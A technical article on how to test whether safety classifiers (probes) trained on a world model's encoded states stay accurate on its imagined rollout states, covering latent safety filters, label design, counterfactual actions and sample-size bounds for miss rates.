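# Testing whether safety predicates can be read from a world model's imagined states

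## Encoded states, imagined states and the safety checks that use them

A world model is a neural network that learns from recorded experience how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. It compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent. Given a series of planned actions, it can also predict the latents that would follow, without any new observations. Robots and driving agents use these predictions to compare plans before acting, and roboticists have recently begun using them to screen plans for danger. Because the numbers in a latent aren't labeled with what they represent, researchers have to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from them whether a predicted future contains a collision.

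Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, studied a case of this kind in the CARLA driving simulator. A car drives along a highway with a stationary obstacle in its way. Its world model encodes a 64-by-64-pixel image, plus readings such as speed and steering, as a latent of 320 numbers, and a classifier uses this latent to compute a score for "obstacle present". The model then receives no more images. It predicts fifteen further latents in sequence, using the car's planned actions, and the same classifier scores each one. A planner looking for a way around the obstacle must rely on such predictions alone, so the obstacle has to remain detectable in them.

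A safety predicate is a yes-or-no property of the real state that a safety requirement refers to, such as "an obstacle is ahead". A safety verifier is any procedure that decides from predicted trajectories whether a state, an action or a policy is safe. Engineers usually train a probe to read the predicate from latents computed from real observations, and the verifier then applies the probe to predicted latents. The probe may fail on predicted latents because the world model computes them differently.

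### Two ways to compute a latent

The car's model is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), a design that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for a planning agent called PlaNet. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, give the form that their later agent DreamerV3 uses. Writing $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at time $t$, its core is

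$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ is the model's memory, which a fixed function $f$ computes from the previous memory, latent and action. The encoder $q$ takes the memory and the new observation and gives a probability distribution, from which the model draws the encoded latent $z_t$. The predictor $p$ gives a distribution for the same quantity from the memory alone, and the model draws the imagined latent $\hat{z}_t$ from it. Most papers call these two distributions the posterior and the prior. A probe normally takes the memory and the latent joined together as input, which in the CARLA car means 256 numbers for the memory and 64 for the latent.

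A rollout is a chain of predictions. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) starts each rollout from an encoded latent in a recorded sequence and uses the predictor to generate every later latent. The depth $k$ is the number of prediction steps since the last real observation. At depth 1 the memory is still sound, because $f$ computed it from an encoded latent, and only the 64-number part lacks the new observation. From depth 2 on, the memory also comes from imagined latents, so nothing a probe reads has been updated with real data.

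Training moves the encoder's and predictor's distributions closer together. At each step of a recorded sequence, the loss includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$ and $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the encoded one. DreamerV3 applies this term twice, with a weight of 1 to move the predictor toward the encoder and a weight of 0.1 to make the encoder's output easier to predict. It ignores both terms when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so that training can focus on reconstructing the input and predicting rewards. This threshold can hide errors about yes-or-no facts. If the encoder is certain that an obstacle is present and the predictor gives it even odds, the error adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence. If the rest of the prediction is good enough to keep the total below 1 nat, neither term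 penalizes the error.

The predictor is also trained over shorter distances than it is used for. The KL terms always compare the two distributions one step after an encoded latent, so the predictor's training signal never passes through a chain of several predictions, as Hafner and colleagues pointed out in the PlaNet paper. A perfect one-step predictor would also be perfect over many steps, but when capacity is limited, the model that predicts best one step ahead is generally not the one that predicts best ten steps ahead. Hafner and colleagues devised an extra loss that trains predictions at every distance up to a limit. It helped several other models but slightly lowered the RSSM's performance, and they left it out of the final agent. PlaNet nevertheless plans 12 steps ahead and DreamerV3 trains its policy on rollouts of 16 steps, although prediction errors tend to grow over such distances.

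Joint-embedding models predict latents more simply. The compact version in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) has an encoder $E$ that maps an observation to an embedding and a predictor $P$ that maps an embedding and an action to the next embedding. A rollout feeds each predicted embedding back into $P$. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the encoder's embedding of the actual next observation, plus a term that stops the encoder from mapping every observation to the same embedding. No part of the model reconstructs the image. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains such a model directly from pixels with only these two loss terms.

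Here the encoded latent is the output of $E$ and the imagined latent is the output of $P$. These models usually have no sampled prior, so the same start and actions always give the same rollout. *VJEPA* (2026) is an exception because its predictor is probabilistic. Training again centers on one-step prediction, although the action-conditioned model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) adds a loss on two-step rollouts. So these models, like the RSSM, have a mismatch between short training distances and long rollouts.

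### What a probe's score shows

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the world model, collects latents together with the true value of some property, and fits a small classifier or regression to predict the property from the latents. If the probe does well on data it has not seen, the latents encode the property in a form that this type of probe can extract. Kwon and colleagues instead trained their probe alongside the world model and froze it before the test, so the label could shape the latents too.

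Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, provides a recent example. The study covers two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong: IRIS, which turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts further tokens with a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. Zhang ran 10,000 frames per game through each model, recorded the activations of every layer, and fitted both a linear regression and a small neural network to the true game state stored in the console's memory. The measure is R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always answering with the average, and a negative value is worse than that. For Breakout, the best layers gave these values:

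| Read from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, small network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

The paddle column is the least informative, despite having the most impressive results, because raw pixels give the same results without the world model. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence, since it can be read from the models' activations but not with the pixel baseline. A probe for the ball's height reaches only about 0.6, which would be a poor basis for any safety decision that depended on height.

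A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be unable to extract it. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position and the small network scored 0.91 on the same activations, so the information was there in a form the linear probe could not extract. The same ambiguity applies when a probe fails on imagined latents.

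Zhang also tested whether the models use the information that the probes find. Pushing IRIS's hidden states along a probe's direction changed the predicted tokens, and larger pushes changed them more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This suggests that the directions matter to the model's output, but the evidence is limited because a larger push in almost any direction might have a larger effect, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

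The main limitation for a safety verifier is that the probe scores mostly reflected how well the model compresses the current frame. Probes scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position on the output of IRIS's image encoder, and only 0.85 after the transformer. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes cannot fully evaluate the part of the model that handles change over time. The study reports no test on rollouts, so its good scores do not show that probes would work on them.

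No probe can recover information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if a safe and an unsafe state share one latent, any filter whose only inputs are the latent and the action will classify both the same way, and so get one of them wrong. World models can merge such states without any sign of a problem during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that matters for choosing a safe action.

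R² suits positions and scores, but for yes-or-no predicates researchers mostly report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose the probe outputs a number that should be higher for more dangerous states. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe state gets a higher number than a randomly drawn safe one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means every unsafe state gets a higher number than every safe one.

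A verifier has to cut that ranking at some threshold. Its missed-hazard rate is the share of unsafe states it accepts as safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe states it blocks as unsafe. These rates can change even when the AUC does not. For example, if every hazard score drops by the same amount on imagined latents, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a threshold fixed beforehand misses more hazards.

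### How a latent safety filter works

The most developed use of such readings is the latent safety filter, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A safety filter sits between a robot's ordinary controller and its motors. It passes on the controller's proposed action if that action looks safe and otherwise substitutes a protective one. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that are easy to see but hard to write as equations, such as spilling candy from an open bag. They built the filter in four steps.

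The first component is a failure classifier, a function $l(z)$ that should be positive for safe latents and negative for failures. It is a probe for the predicate "a failure is under way". Nakamura and colleagues trained it on encoded latents from labeled images. For the candy task, the lead author labeled 1,300 recordings in about two and a half hours by marking the frame at which each failure began.

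**The safety value.** A classifier of present failures reacts too late. Once the robot has yanked the bag upward by its closed end, the candy will fall whatever happens next, even if none has fallen yet. The second component, the safety value $V$, extends the classifier to such doomed states through a rule called the safety backup:

$$V(z) = \min\{\, l(z),\ \max_{a} V(z') \,\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent that follows $z$ under action $a$. The value of a latent is the smaller of two numbers, the safety margin now and the value of the next latent under the best available action. Applied over and over, the rule makes $V$ the worst margin that the robot will meet if it always acts as safely as it can. A negative $V$ means that no choice of actions avoids the failure. In one simulated sequence a robot arm knocked two blocks over. The classifier $l$ registered the failure at step 28, when the blocks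 lay flat, while $V$ had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

**Learning the value.** A latent has hundreds of dimensions, so nobody can solve this equation exactly. Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ with reinforcement learning, using a slightly discounted rule. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, write it in a form that shows where the world model enters. The rule first computes the backup as before, now from an imagined next latent, and then mixes in a little of the present margin:

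$$b_t = \min\{\, \max_{a} V(\hat{z}_{t+1}),\ l(z_t) \,\}$$

$$V(z_t) = \gamma\, b_t + (1-\gamma)\, l(z_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is just below 1 (Nakamura and colleagues used 0.9999), which guarantees that the repeated backup converges to a single solution. The hat marks an imagined latent. If the model samples its predictions, the rule averages over the samples. Learning requires no interaction with the real robot. In their experiment with a simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues encoded a random recorded observation, rolled the model forward 25 steps, and then restarted from another observation to keep the latents from drifting too far from the training data.

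When the controller proposes an action at run time, the filter computes one imagined step $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ and looks up its value. If $V(\hat{z}_{t+1})$ exceeds a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the protective policy takes over. In theory the threshold is zero. Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real robot to leave a safety margin, whereas conformal calibration derives a threshold from a chosen error rate. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same structure and lets a user specify the failure at run time with a picture.

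The backup term $l(z_t)$ applies the failure classifier $l$ to an encoded latent at the first step of a rollout. At every later step, $z_t$ is an output of the predictor. In a 25-step rollout, 24 of the 25 backups therefore apply $l$ to an imagined latent, although it was trained only on encoded ones. A transferred probe is one trained on encoded latents and applied unchanged to imagined ones, so the failure classifier is a transferred probe in those 24 backups.

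| Stage | Function | Latents it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Training the failure classifier | $l$ | encoded |
| Learning the value, first backup of a rollout | $l$ | encoded |
| Learning the value, all later backups | $l$ | imagined |
| Learning the value, next-step term | $V$ | imagined |
| Checking a proposed action | $V$ | imagined, depth 1 |

Through the backup, an error in one imagined state can affect the values of earlier states. Suppose a car is three steps from a wall it can no longer avoid, and $l$ is +1 before the impact and −1 at the impact. If the readings are correct, the minimum carries the −1 back to the present and the filter intervenes. If the imagined latent at the third step no longer represents the wall, $l$ is read as +1 there, and $V$ is about +1 for the whole approach. Cao and Bansal describe this danger, in which a world model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions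 and so delays the intervention. They produced it in a simulation by training a world model of a small car on ordinary ground and then adding a slippery patch where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The existing filters they tested did not respond strongly enough, and the car hit the obstacle.

### What is known about readings on imagined latents

The published results for latent safety filters are encouraging but limited. In a simulated-car experiment, Nakamura and colleagues compared the sign of $V$ with the correct answer, which they could compute for every position and heading. Of all states, 0.3% were unsafe ones that $V$ rated safe, and 2.1% were safe ones that it rated unsafe. About 22% of the states were truly unsafe, so $V$ missed roughly 1.4% of hazards and raised false alarms on roughly 2.7% of safe states. The same learning method with direct access to the car's true position missed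 about 5% of hazards and raised false alarms on about 1% of safe states, so working from images reduced accuracy very little here. But the comparison used latents that the encoder had computed from real images, while the run-time check uses predicted latents.

Task results do depend on the predictions. On the block task, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% over 50 starting positions. On the real robot, a deliberately poor controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter could not have done this unless the imagined latents carried a good deal of usable information. But we cannot tell from a count of spills whether the remaining failures came from the classifier, the predictor, the learned value or the protective policy. Nakamura and colleagues say that errors in the learned parts leave the method without formal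 assurances.

One of their stress tests suggests a failure in the transition model. The filter had seen only red Skittles bags in training. It also prevented spills from green and purple ones, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. An analysis of the image encoder's output showed that it represents all these bags similarly. They suspect that the encoder coped with the new bags but the transition model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves. This hypothesis rests on a few replayed motions, but a test on encoded latents would miss this kind of failure.

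Older evidence, however, suggests that imagined latents can support accurate readings over many steps. In an appendix to the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues froze the world model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards from its latent states. When they ran the model forward without observations, most of this information remained accurate beyond the planning horizon. But these quantities describe the bodies that dominate every image in simple control tasks, which a model must track to reconstruct the images. Safety predicates usually concern things like an obstacle that fills a few pixels or a failure that seldom occurs in the data, and tracking these does less to reduce the training loss.

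Anyone who relies on a verifier therefore needs to know how often a probe misses hazards and how often it raises false alarms when it reads a safety predicate from a latent $k$ steps into a rollout, and how quickly both rates change as $k$ grows. Probe scores on encoded latents and task success cannot provide these rates.

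## Building the test set: rollouts, actions and labels

Measuring these two rates takes a large set of imagined latents, each with a known depth and a correct answer to check the probe's reading against. Recorded episodes are the cheapest source, because a recording of a drive or a grasp already contains what happened at every later step. A tester can build the set in five steps:

1. Split the recordings by episode. All frames of one episode go to the same part, whether that is training, tuning, setting the threshold or the final test.
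2. Choose a start time $t$ in a test episode and encode the real observations up to $o_t$. A recurrent model needs a run of frames here, since its memory starts out empty.
3. Give the model the actions $a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots$ without any further images, and save the imagined latent at every depth $k$ up to the largest depth that the verifier uses.
4. Run the encoder over the real frames up to $o_{t+k}$ and save the encoded latent for each of the same moments.
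5. Store each imagined latent with its encoded partner and the true value of the predicate at time $t+k$, and note the depth, the start time and the episode.

The encoded partner is a control. Suppose a probe misses 9% of obstacles on imagined latents at depth 10. If it also misses 8% on the encoded latents of the same frames, those obstacles were hard to detect anyway, perhaps because they were small or far off. If it misses only 2% on the encoded latents, most of the errors come from the missing observations. Comparing the imagined latents at depth 10 with the encoded latent at the start would be less informative, because the scene changes over ten steps.

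*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) tests a reproduction of LeWorldModel in a simple two-room environment. The model predicted forward under the recorded actions, and Singh compared each imagined latent with the encoder's latent for the real frame at the same moment. Each prediction step covers five environment steps, so the imagined latent at depth 15 corresponds to the real frame 75 environment steps after the start. Pairing it with a different frame would lower the measured agreement even if the model's predictions were accurate.

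Splitting by episode matters because neighboring frames are nearly identical. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, used 240 simulated runs of an emergency-braking car, recorded at 20 frames per second. It assigned 150 whole runs to training, 40 to validation and 50 to the held-out set, with a similar mix of lighting in each. If the runs had been split by frame, most test images would have been recorded a twentieth of a second before or after a training image. The test set also has to exclude the world model's own training data, because the model's imagined rollouts may be more accurate for episodes it was trained on than for new ones.

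### Outcome labels and content labels

The true value stored in step 5 is an outcome label, which records whether the predicate holds in the real state reached by executing the same actions. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) trained its safety predictors on labels of this type. Each example pairs a short series of images and actions with whether the car or cart was safe $k$ steps later.

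A content label records whether the predicate is true in the scene that the imagined latent depicts, whether or not that scene occurs. Someone usually has to look at the scene to assign the label, so the latent must first be decoded into an image. For instance, Mao and colleagues labeled 500 predicted images by hand. Most joint-embedding models have no decoder, and one added afterward may omit objects that the latent represents or add objects that are not in it.

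With both labels, a tester can separate a probe's errors from the world model's:

| Comparison | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|
| Probe's reading and content label | The probe misread the depicted scene |
| Content label and outcome label | The world model predicted a different future |
| Probe's reading and outcome label | The verifier would miss a hazard or raise a false alarm |

The verifier can be right by luck when two errors cancel out, for example when the model wrongly predicts a clear road and the probe wrongly detects an obstacle there.

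*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) makes two of these comparisons, on 50 samples per task, for a robot world model that generates both video and a reward. The first tests the world model by measuring how often success or failure in the final generated frames matched the true result. The second tests a reading that a planner could use, by measuring how often the predicted reward matched the true result when a reward above 0.9 counted as success.

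Such matching has to be done case by case. *PiL-World* (2026) had three human judges label both the real robot's execution and the predicted rollout, so each case has both labels. However, it measures agreement as the difference between the two overall success rates. If half the real attempts succeeded, a model that predicted the opposite outcome for every attempt would get a perfect score.

The outcome label and the content label can differ when a hazard is not yet in view. For example, a car approaches a blind bend that hides a stalled truck. At the start of the rollout, the camera shows an empty road. Ten steps later the truck is in plain view, so the outcome label is "obstacle ahead", and the encoded latent can represent the truck because the encoder has received its image. The imagined latent comes from frames without the truck and depicts an empty road, so its content label is "clear".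 A probe that outputs "clear" therefore reads the latent correctly, even though it misses the hazard.

Retraining the probe cannot fix this, and no world model could predict this particular truck. A good model can only learn how often such bends hide an obstacle. If 4% do, the best possible output is a 4% chance of an obstacle. Past images don't determine the true state, so Mao and colleagues treat future safety as a random event and predict its probability given those images.

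It therefore helps to mark whether the hazard appeared anywhere in the encoded frames and to report the two groups separately. A simulator can provide this label by counting the obstacle's pixels, as *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) does. Hazards that first appear after those frames still belong in the overall miss rate, since the car can hit them too.

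Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the curb in full view and steps into the road in half of all such situations, whatever the car does. A perfect world model would sample a future with the pedestrian in the road half the time. Each rollout would be plausible, but half of them would not match what happened.

Rarer hazards make the problem worse. If the pedestrian steps out with probability $p$, a single rollout from a perfect model agrees with the outcome with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.1$ this is 82%, but a verifier using that rollout and a perfect probe would still miss 90% of the cases where the pedestrian steps out, because only one rollout in ten shows it happening.

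The right target is a probability over many samples. From the same start and the same actions, the tester draws $N$ rollouts, sets $r_i = 1$ if the probe reads rollout $i$ as unsafe at depth $k$ and $r_i = 0$ otherwise, and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The standard error of a probability $p$ estimated from $N$ rollouts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or 3 percentage points for $p = 0.1$ and 100 rollouts. Checking estimates near 10% requires a large group of starts with such estimates, about a tenth of which should end unsafe if the estimates are right. A verifier that rejects every plan above 1% would stop for the pedestrian in all of these cases, and about nine in ten stops would be unnecessary.

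Using the most likely latent at each step can be even worse than sampling. If the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1, the most likely future never includes it, however often the tester repeats the rollout. Deterministic joint-embedding models trained on squared error have a related problem. Their best prediction is the average of the possible next embeddings, and the average of "on the curb" and "in the road" may not resemble either. The test should therefore use the same method as the verifier, whether that is one sample, many samples or the most likely value.

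A verifier accepts or rejects actions that a real machine will carry out, so its miss rate has to be measured against real outcomes. Content labels can make it look much safer than it is. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes how this happens in robot manipulation. Most recorded demonstrations are successful, and models trained on them tend to predict success even when the actions lead to failure. After a missed grasp, for example, the predicted video may show the object rising with the gripper. A probe for "object secured" that reads this video correctly would score perfectly on content labels even though the real object was still on the table.

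Li and colleagues also altered recorded robot motions to create 160 test conditions. They had no real videos of the results, so three annotators looked for visible defects in the predicted videos, such as an object hanging in the air. Defects in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48% of videos to 6% after the model was trained further, guided by a reward model that had learned from human judgments of this kind. The predictions clearly became more plausible, but annotators can miss a wrong prediction if it looks realistic. For example, a video of the gripper closing neatly around a cup has no visible defect, even if the same motion would knock the real cup over.

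Content labels are still useful for deciding what to fix. The world model needs work if the depicted scene is wrong, while the probe is probably at fault if the scene is correct but the reading is wrong.

### Recorded actions

Recorded actions already have outcome labels, because the episode shows what they led to, but they only cover past behavior. The driving data for Kwon and colleagues' world model came from an expert, and experts seldom steer toward an obstacle. A test on expert driving therefore contains few plans that head toward obstacles, which are the plans a verifier has to judge.

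A model can even score well on recorded actions while nearly ignoring them, and those scores alone would not reveal the problem. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) studied joint-embedding models of soft objects pushed by a force. When a new command began, Subramanian replaced the recorded action with one from another episode. This changed the error in predicting the recorded future by less than 0.04% in each of four training runs.

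Recorded actions can also reveal the label. Suppose the driver at the blind bend sees the truck at step 6 and brakes at step 7. A rollout that starts before the bend receives the braking command as an input, and a model trained on recordings of careful drivers may predict an obstacle because of it. At run time, a planned action sequence doesn't contain this information, because nobody has seen the truck yet. A tester can measure how much the recorded actions reveal by training a classifier to predict the label from them alone.

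### Actions chosen by the policy

A policy can instead choose each action from the current imagined latent, as it does when a Dreamer agent trains on imagined rollouts. Its actions soon differ from the recorded ones, so the recording no longer provides the labels. The tester can get new labels in two ways, which test different things.

A tester can get a real outcome to compare with an imagined rollout in two ways. The first is to execute the imagined actions from the same real start, without letting the policy react. This gives the outcome label for that action sequence. The second is to run the policy in the real environment, where it responds to real observations and may correct course. This shows whether the agent would be safe when deployed, but the real and imagined actions will differ as soon as the states do. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) used the same trained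 policy for a walking robot in a physics simulator and in a DreamerV3 world model, with 20 rollouts per condition. When the policy chooses its actions separately in each, a tester can compare failure rates but can't pair individual steps.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) define three types of rollout that make a good template for a safety test. They studied RSSM agents on four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs per task, and collected 50-step rollouts of each type from 1,000 random starts.

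| Rollout type | Each latent is predicted from | Actions | Use in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-informed | An encoded latent one step earlier | Chosen by the policy with the help of new observations | Error at depth 1, anywhere in an episode |
| Open-loop prior | The previous imagined latent | Copied from the posterior-informed rollout | Error at depth $k$ for a fixed plan |
| Closed-loop prior | The previous imagined latent | Chosen by the policy from imagined latents | Error at depth $k$ when the policy acts inside the rollout |

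The posterior-informed and open-loop rollouts use the same actions, so at each step they have the same real frame and outcome label. Ten steps into an episode, the posterior-informed latent is one step from a real observation, while the open-loop latent is ten steps from one. Any difference between a probe's errors on the two is therefore due to this depth rather than to harder scenes late in the episode. But the copied actions may hint at the outcome, as a driver's braking hints at a hazard, because the policy chose them after seeing later observations.

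For the closed-loop rollouts, Berger and colleagues simulated the imagined action sequence from the true starting state and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones. The predictions grew less accurate over time. They ran ten rollouts from each start, always taking the policy's preferred action but sampling the model's predictions. In a test like this, each sampled rollout can produce a different action sequence, so each needs its own simulation to get a label.

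### Counterfactual actions

A safe agent would almost never choose some of the plans that a verifier most needs to reject, so the tester has to supply those actions and find out what they lead to. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a protocol for this as future work. A robot or simulator executes several alternative action sequences from the same initial state, with a careful reset before each, and the tester checks whether the predicted outcomes match the actual ones.

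At each step of 200 held-out episodes, Subramanian copied the simulator's full state, including the velocity and deformation of every particle, because an image alone is not enough to restart the simulation. Subramanian then ran one copy with the recorded action, one with an action from a different episode, and one with the average action. After the substituted action ended, the recorded sequence of actions resumed.

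Before relying on resets, a tester should confirm that the simulator produces the same results from the same starting state and actions. Subramanian replayed all 2,000 episodes and found no difference in any of the 393 million stored pixel values. An earlier replay on a Linux machine had not matched the original images exactly, so changing computers can change the images.

After one step, 41.5% of the image pairs were identical, although the swapped command had moved the particles in all of them. No model that predicts from images could be expected to tell those futures apart, so Subramanian looked separately at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. Even for these pairs, the median change in the predicted embedding in two training runs was only about 0.5% and 2% of the change in the encoder's embedding of the true result, so these models were underusing the action.

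The most useful pairs for a safety test share a starting point but have different labels, such as one plan that passes the obstacle and another that hits it. If the model ignores actions, a probe reading from it would give both plans the same label and get exactly one right. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) lists several sources of alternative plans, including random sequences, policy proposals, a planner's candidates and stored experience. Plans picked by a search should be tested separately, because the search may favor plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly. Simulating alternative actions can also supply training data, as in *UWM-JEPA* (2026), which simulates freshly sampled actions to create prediction targets.

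**Fixed or fresh randomness.** When the simulator contains chance events, the tester must decide whether each reset repeats them. Suppose braking and swerving each lead to a collision 10% of the time, depending on what a pedestrian does. The same pedestrian movements might cause a collision under either action, so that neither action would prevent it in 10% of cases. Alternatively, the movements that cause a collision might be different for each action, so that at least one action always works. Recordings can't distinguish these possibilities, because each event shows the result of only one action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that even a perfect model of recorded transitions doesn't determine which outcome an alternative action would have had in the same event. *WhatIf* (2026) likewise notes that two systems can have the same outcome probabilities for every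 action and still differ in the effect of switching actions in an individual case.

A verifier has to decide before any chance events happen, so it needs the probability of harm under each action. The tester should repeat each plan with fresh randomness and record how often it ends unsafe. This frequency is a direct estimate of the probability of harm, and the sampled rollouts should match it. Repeating the same random events suits a different question, such as whether braking would have prevented a particular crash.

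In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues recommend evaluating hazard forecasts separately by prediction horizon, and separating ordinary driving or handling from near-collisions and moments of contact. They also propose testing counterfactual consistency by comparing alternative action sequences from the same initial state and checking whether the predicted differences match a trusted reference.

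Their paired-candidate protocol runs a fixed set of plans both in the world model and in an independent simulator or controlled testbed. The tester then counts how many unsafe plans the model rates as feasible and how many safe ones it rules out. They present these steps as recommendations because they found no established protocol of this kind.

The reference needs to be independent of the model under test. If a world model learned from a simulator that has no ice, both may predict that the car stops in time, but their agreement is not evidence that a real car would do so on an icy road. Wang and colleagues point out that most datasets contain only the trajectory that happened, and that replaying alternatives on physical machines may be unsafe. In practice, most counterfactual labels will have to come from simulators.

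### Mistakes that distort the measured decline

Kwon and colleagues gave each sequence a single label. They collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and started each obstacle rollout when the car encountered the obstacle. They counted that sequence as an obstacle case at all 15 depths of the car's plan. They acknowledge that they had no obstacle labels aligned with the imagined steps.

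This can create an apparent decline where there is none. If the plan takes the car past the obstacle by step 12, a latent that no longer represents an obstacle ahead is correct, but the fixed label counts it as an error. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the obstacle sequences have become clear by depth $k$, and the probe scores them like any other clear scene. If the AUC with correct labels is $A$, the measured value will be

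$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-s)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

If $A = 0.85$ and a fifth of the labels are out of date, the measured AUC drops to 0.78 even though the probe makes no more mistakes. Executing the planned actions in the simulator and checking the predicate at every step removes this problem.

**Episodes that are too short.** Singh could not test depth 20 because three starting frames and twenty predictions of five steps each require a clip of 102 frames, and the episodes had at most 101. Short episodes can also bias comparisons between depths if they allow deep rollouts from only some starts. Subramanian's 200 test episodes had 16 observations each, so they provided 3,000 pairs at a horizon of one step, 2,600 at three and 2,200 at five. The longer horizons excluded the latest starts. If late scenes are more dangerous, the test gets easier with depth. The comparison stays fair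 if every depth is tested only on starts that allow the full depth.

Many simulators end the episode when a crash happens, so a start three steps before a crash has no real frame at depth 10. If the tester drops such starts, the test at greater depths loses its most dangerous cases. Keeping the "unsafe" label for all depths after the crash avoids this, although those entries have no encoded real frame to compare with the imagined state.

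A probe can score well by recognizing where obstacles tend to stand. Kwon and colleagues took their sequences from routes with two or three stationary obstacles each, so a probe could learn the places as well as the objects. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) avoids this by pairing every hazard scene in its matched CARLA test with an otherwise identical scene without the obstacle. A probe that recognizes only the location would give both scenes the same score.

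Testing in new places also helps, but isn't conclusive. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety*, linear classifiers reading the vision encoder's output were 75% accurate at identifying which of 18 obstacle types was present in layouts they had not been trained on. According to the study, they may still have used features of the scene associated with each obstacle. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results for new routes, maps and objects separately from results on random splits.

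Rollouts may contain too few unsafe cases for a good test. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) collected 25,000 frames from 25 episodes of a simulated racing task, and only 83 (0.33%) had a safety cost. On another level of the task, 269 frames (1.08%) did. The paper also fitted the settings of its hazard score on the same frames it used for evaluation, which a tester may be tempted to do when unsafe cases are this scarce. Its AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78 therefore don't estimate performance on new data.

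Mao and colleagues used simulators for two of their three systems, partly because real-world data rarely contain safety violations. They found that the balance of safe and unsafe labels changed with the prediction horizon, and resampled the training data to get equal numbers of each. But repeating the same unsafe cases in a test set would add no information and would make the sample look larger than it is.

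A better way to get more unsafe cases is to start rollouts near hazards or execute dangerous plans in a simulator. But staged hazards may be easier to detect than real ones. Suppose a probe misses 1% of stalled vehicles and 20% of small debris. If hazards on real roads are 70% stalled vehicles and 30% debris, the probe misses 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7% of them. A test set with much less debris would give a far lower miss rate.

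### How many unsafe rollouts are enough

The precision of a miss rate depends on the number of unsafe cases, however many safe ones the test contains. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent unsafe rollouts is $(1-m)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $m$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$m_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 rollouts without a miss the limit is 2.95%. A probe that misses about one hazard in 34 could therefore produce this perfect result 5% of the time. The same calculation with the binomial distribution covers tests with some misses:

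| Independent unsafe rollouts | Misses | Upper limit on the true miss rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

If one in a hundred recorded episodes contains a hazard, finding 299 independent hazards takes about 30,000 episodes. This is another reason to use simulators, despite doubts about how well they match reality.

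These figures hold for a single depth chosen in advance. To get limits that hold simultaneously at 15 depths, a tester can divide the 5% error allowance by 15. With 100 unsafe rollouts and no misses, the limit at each depth then rises from 3.0% to 5.5%.

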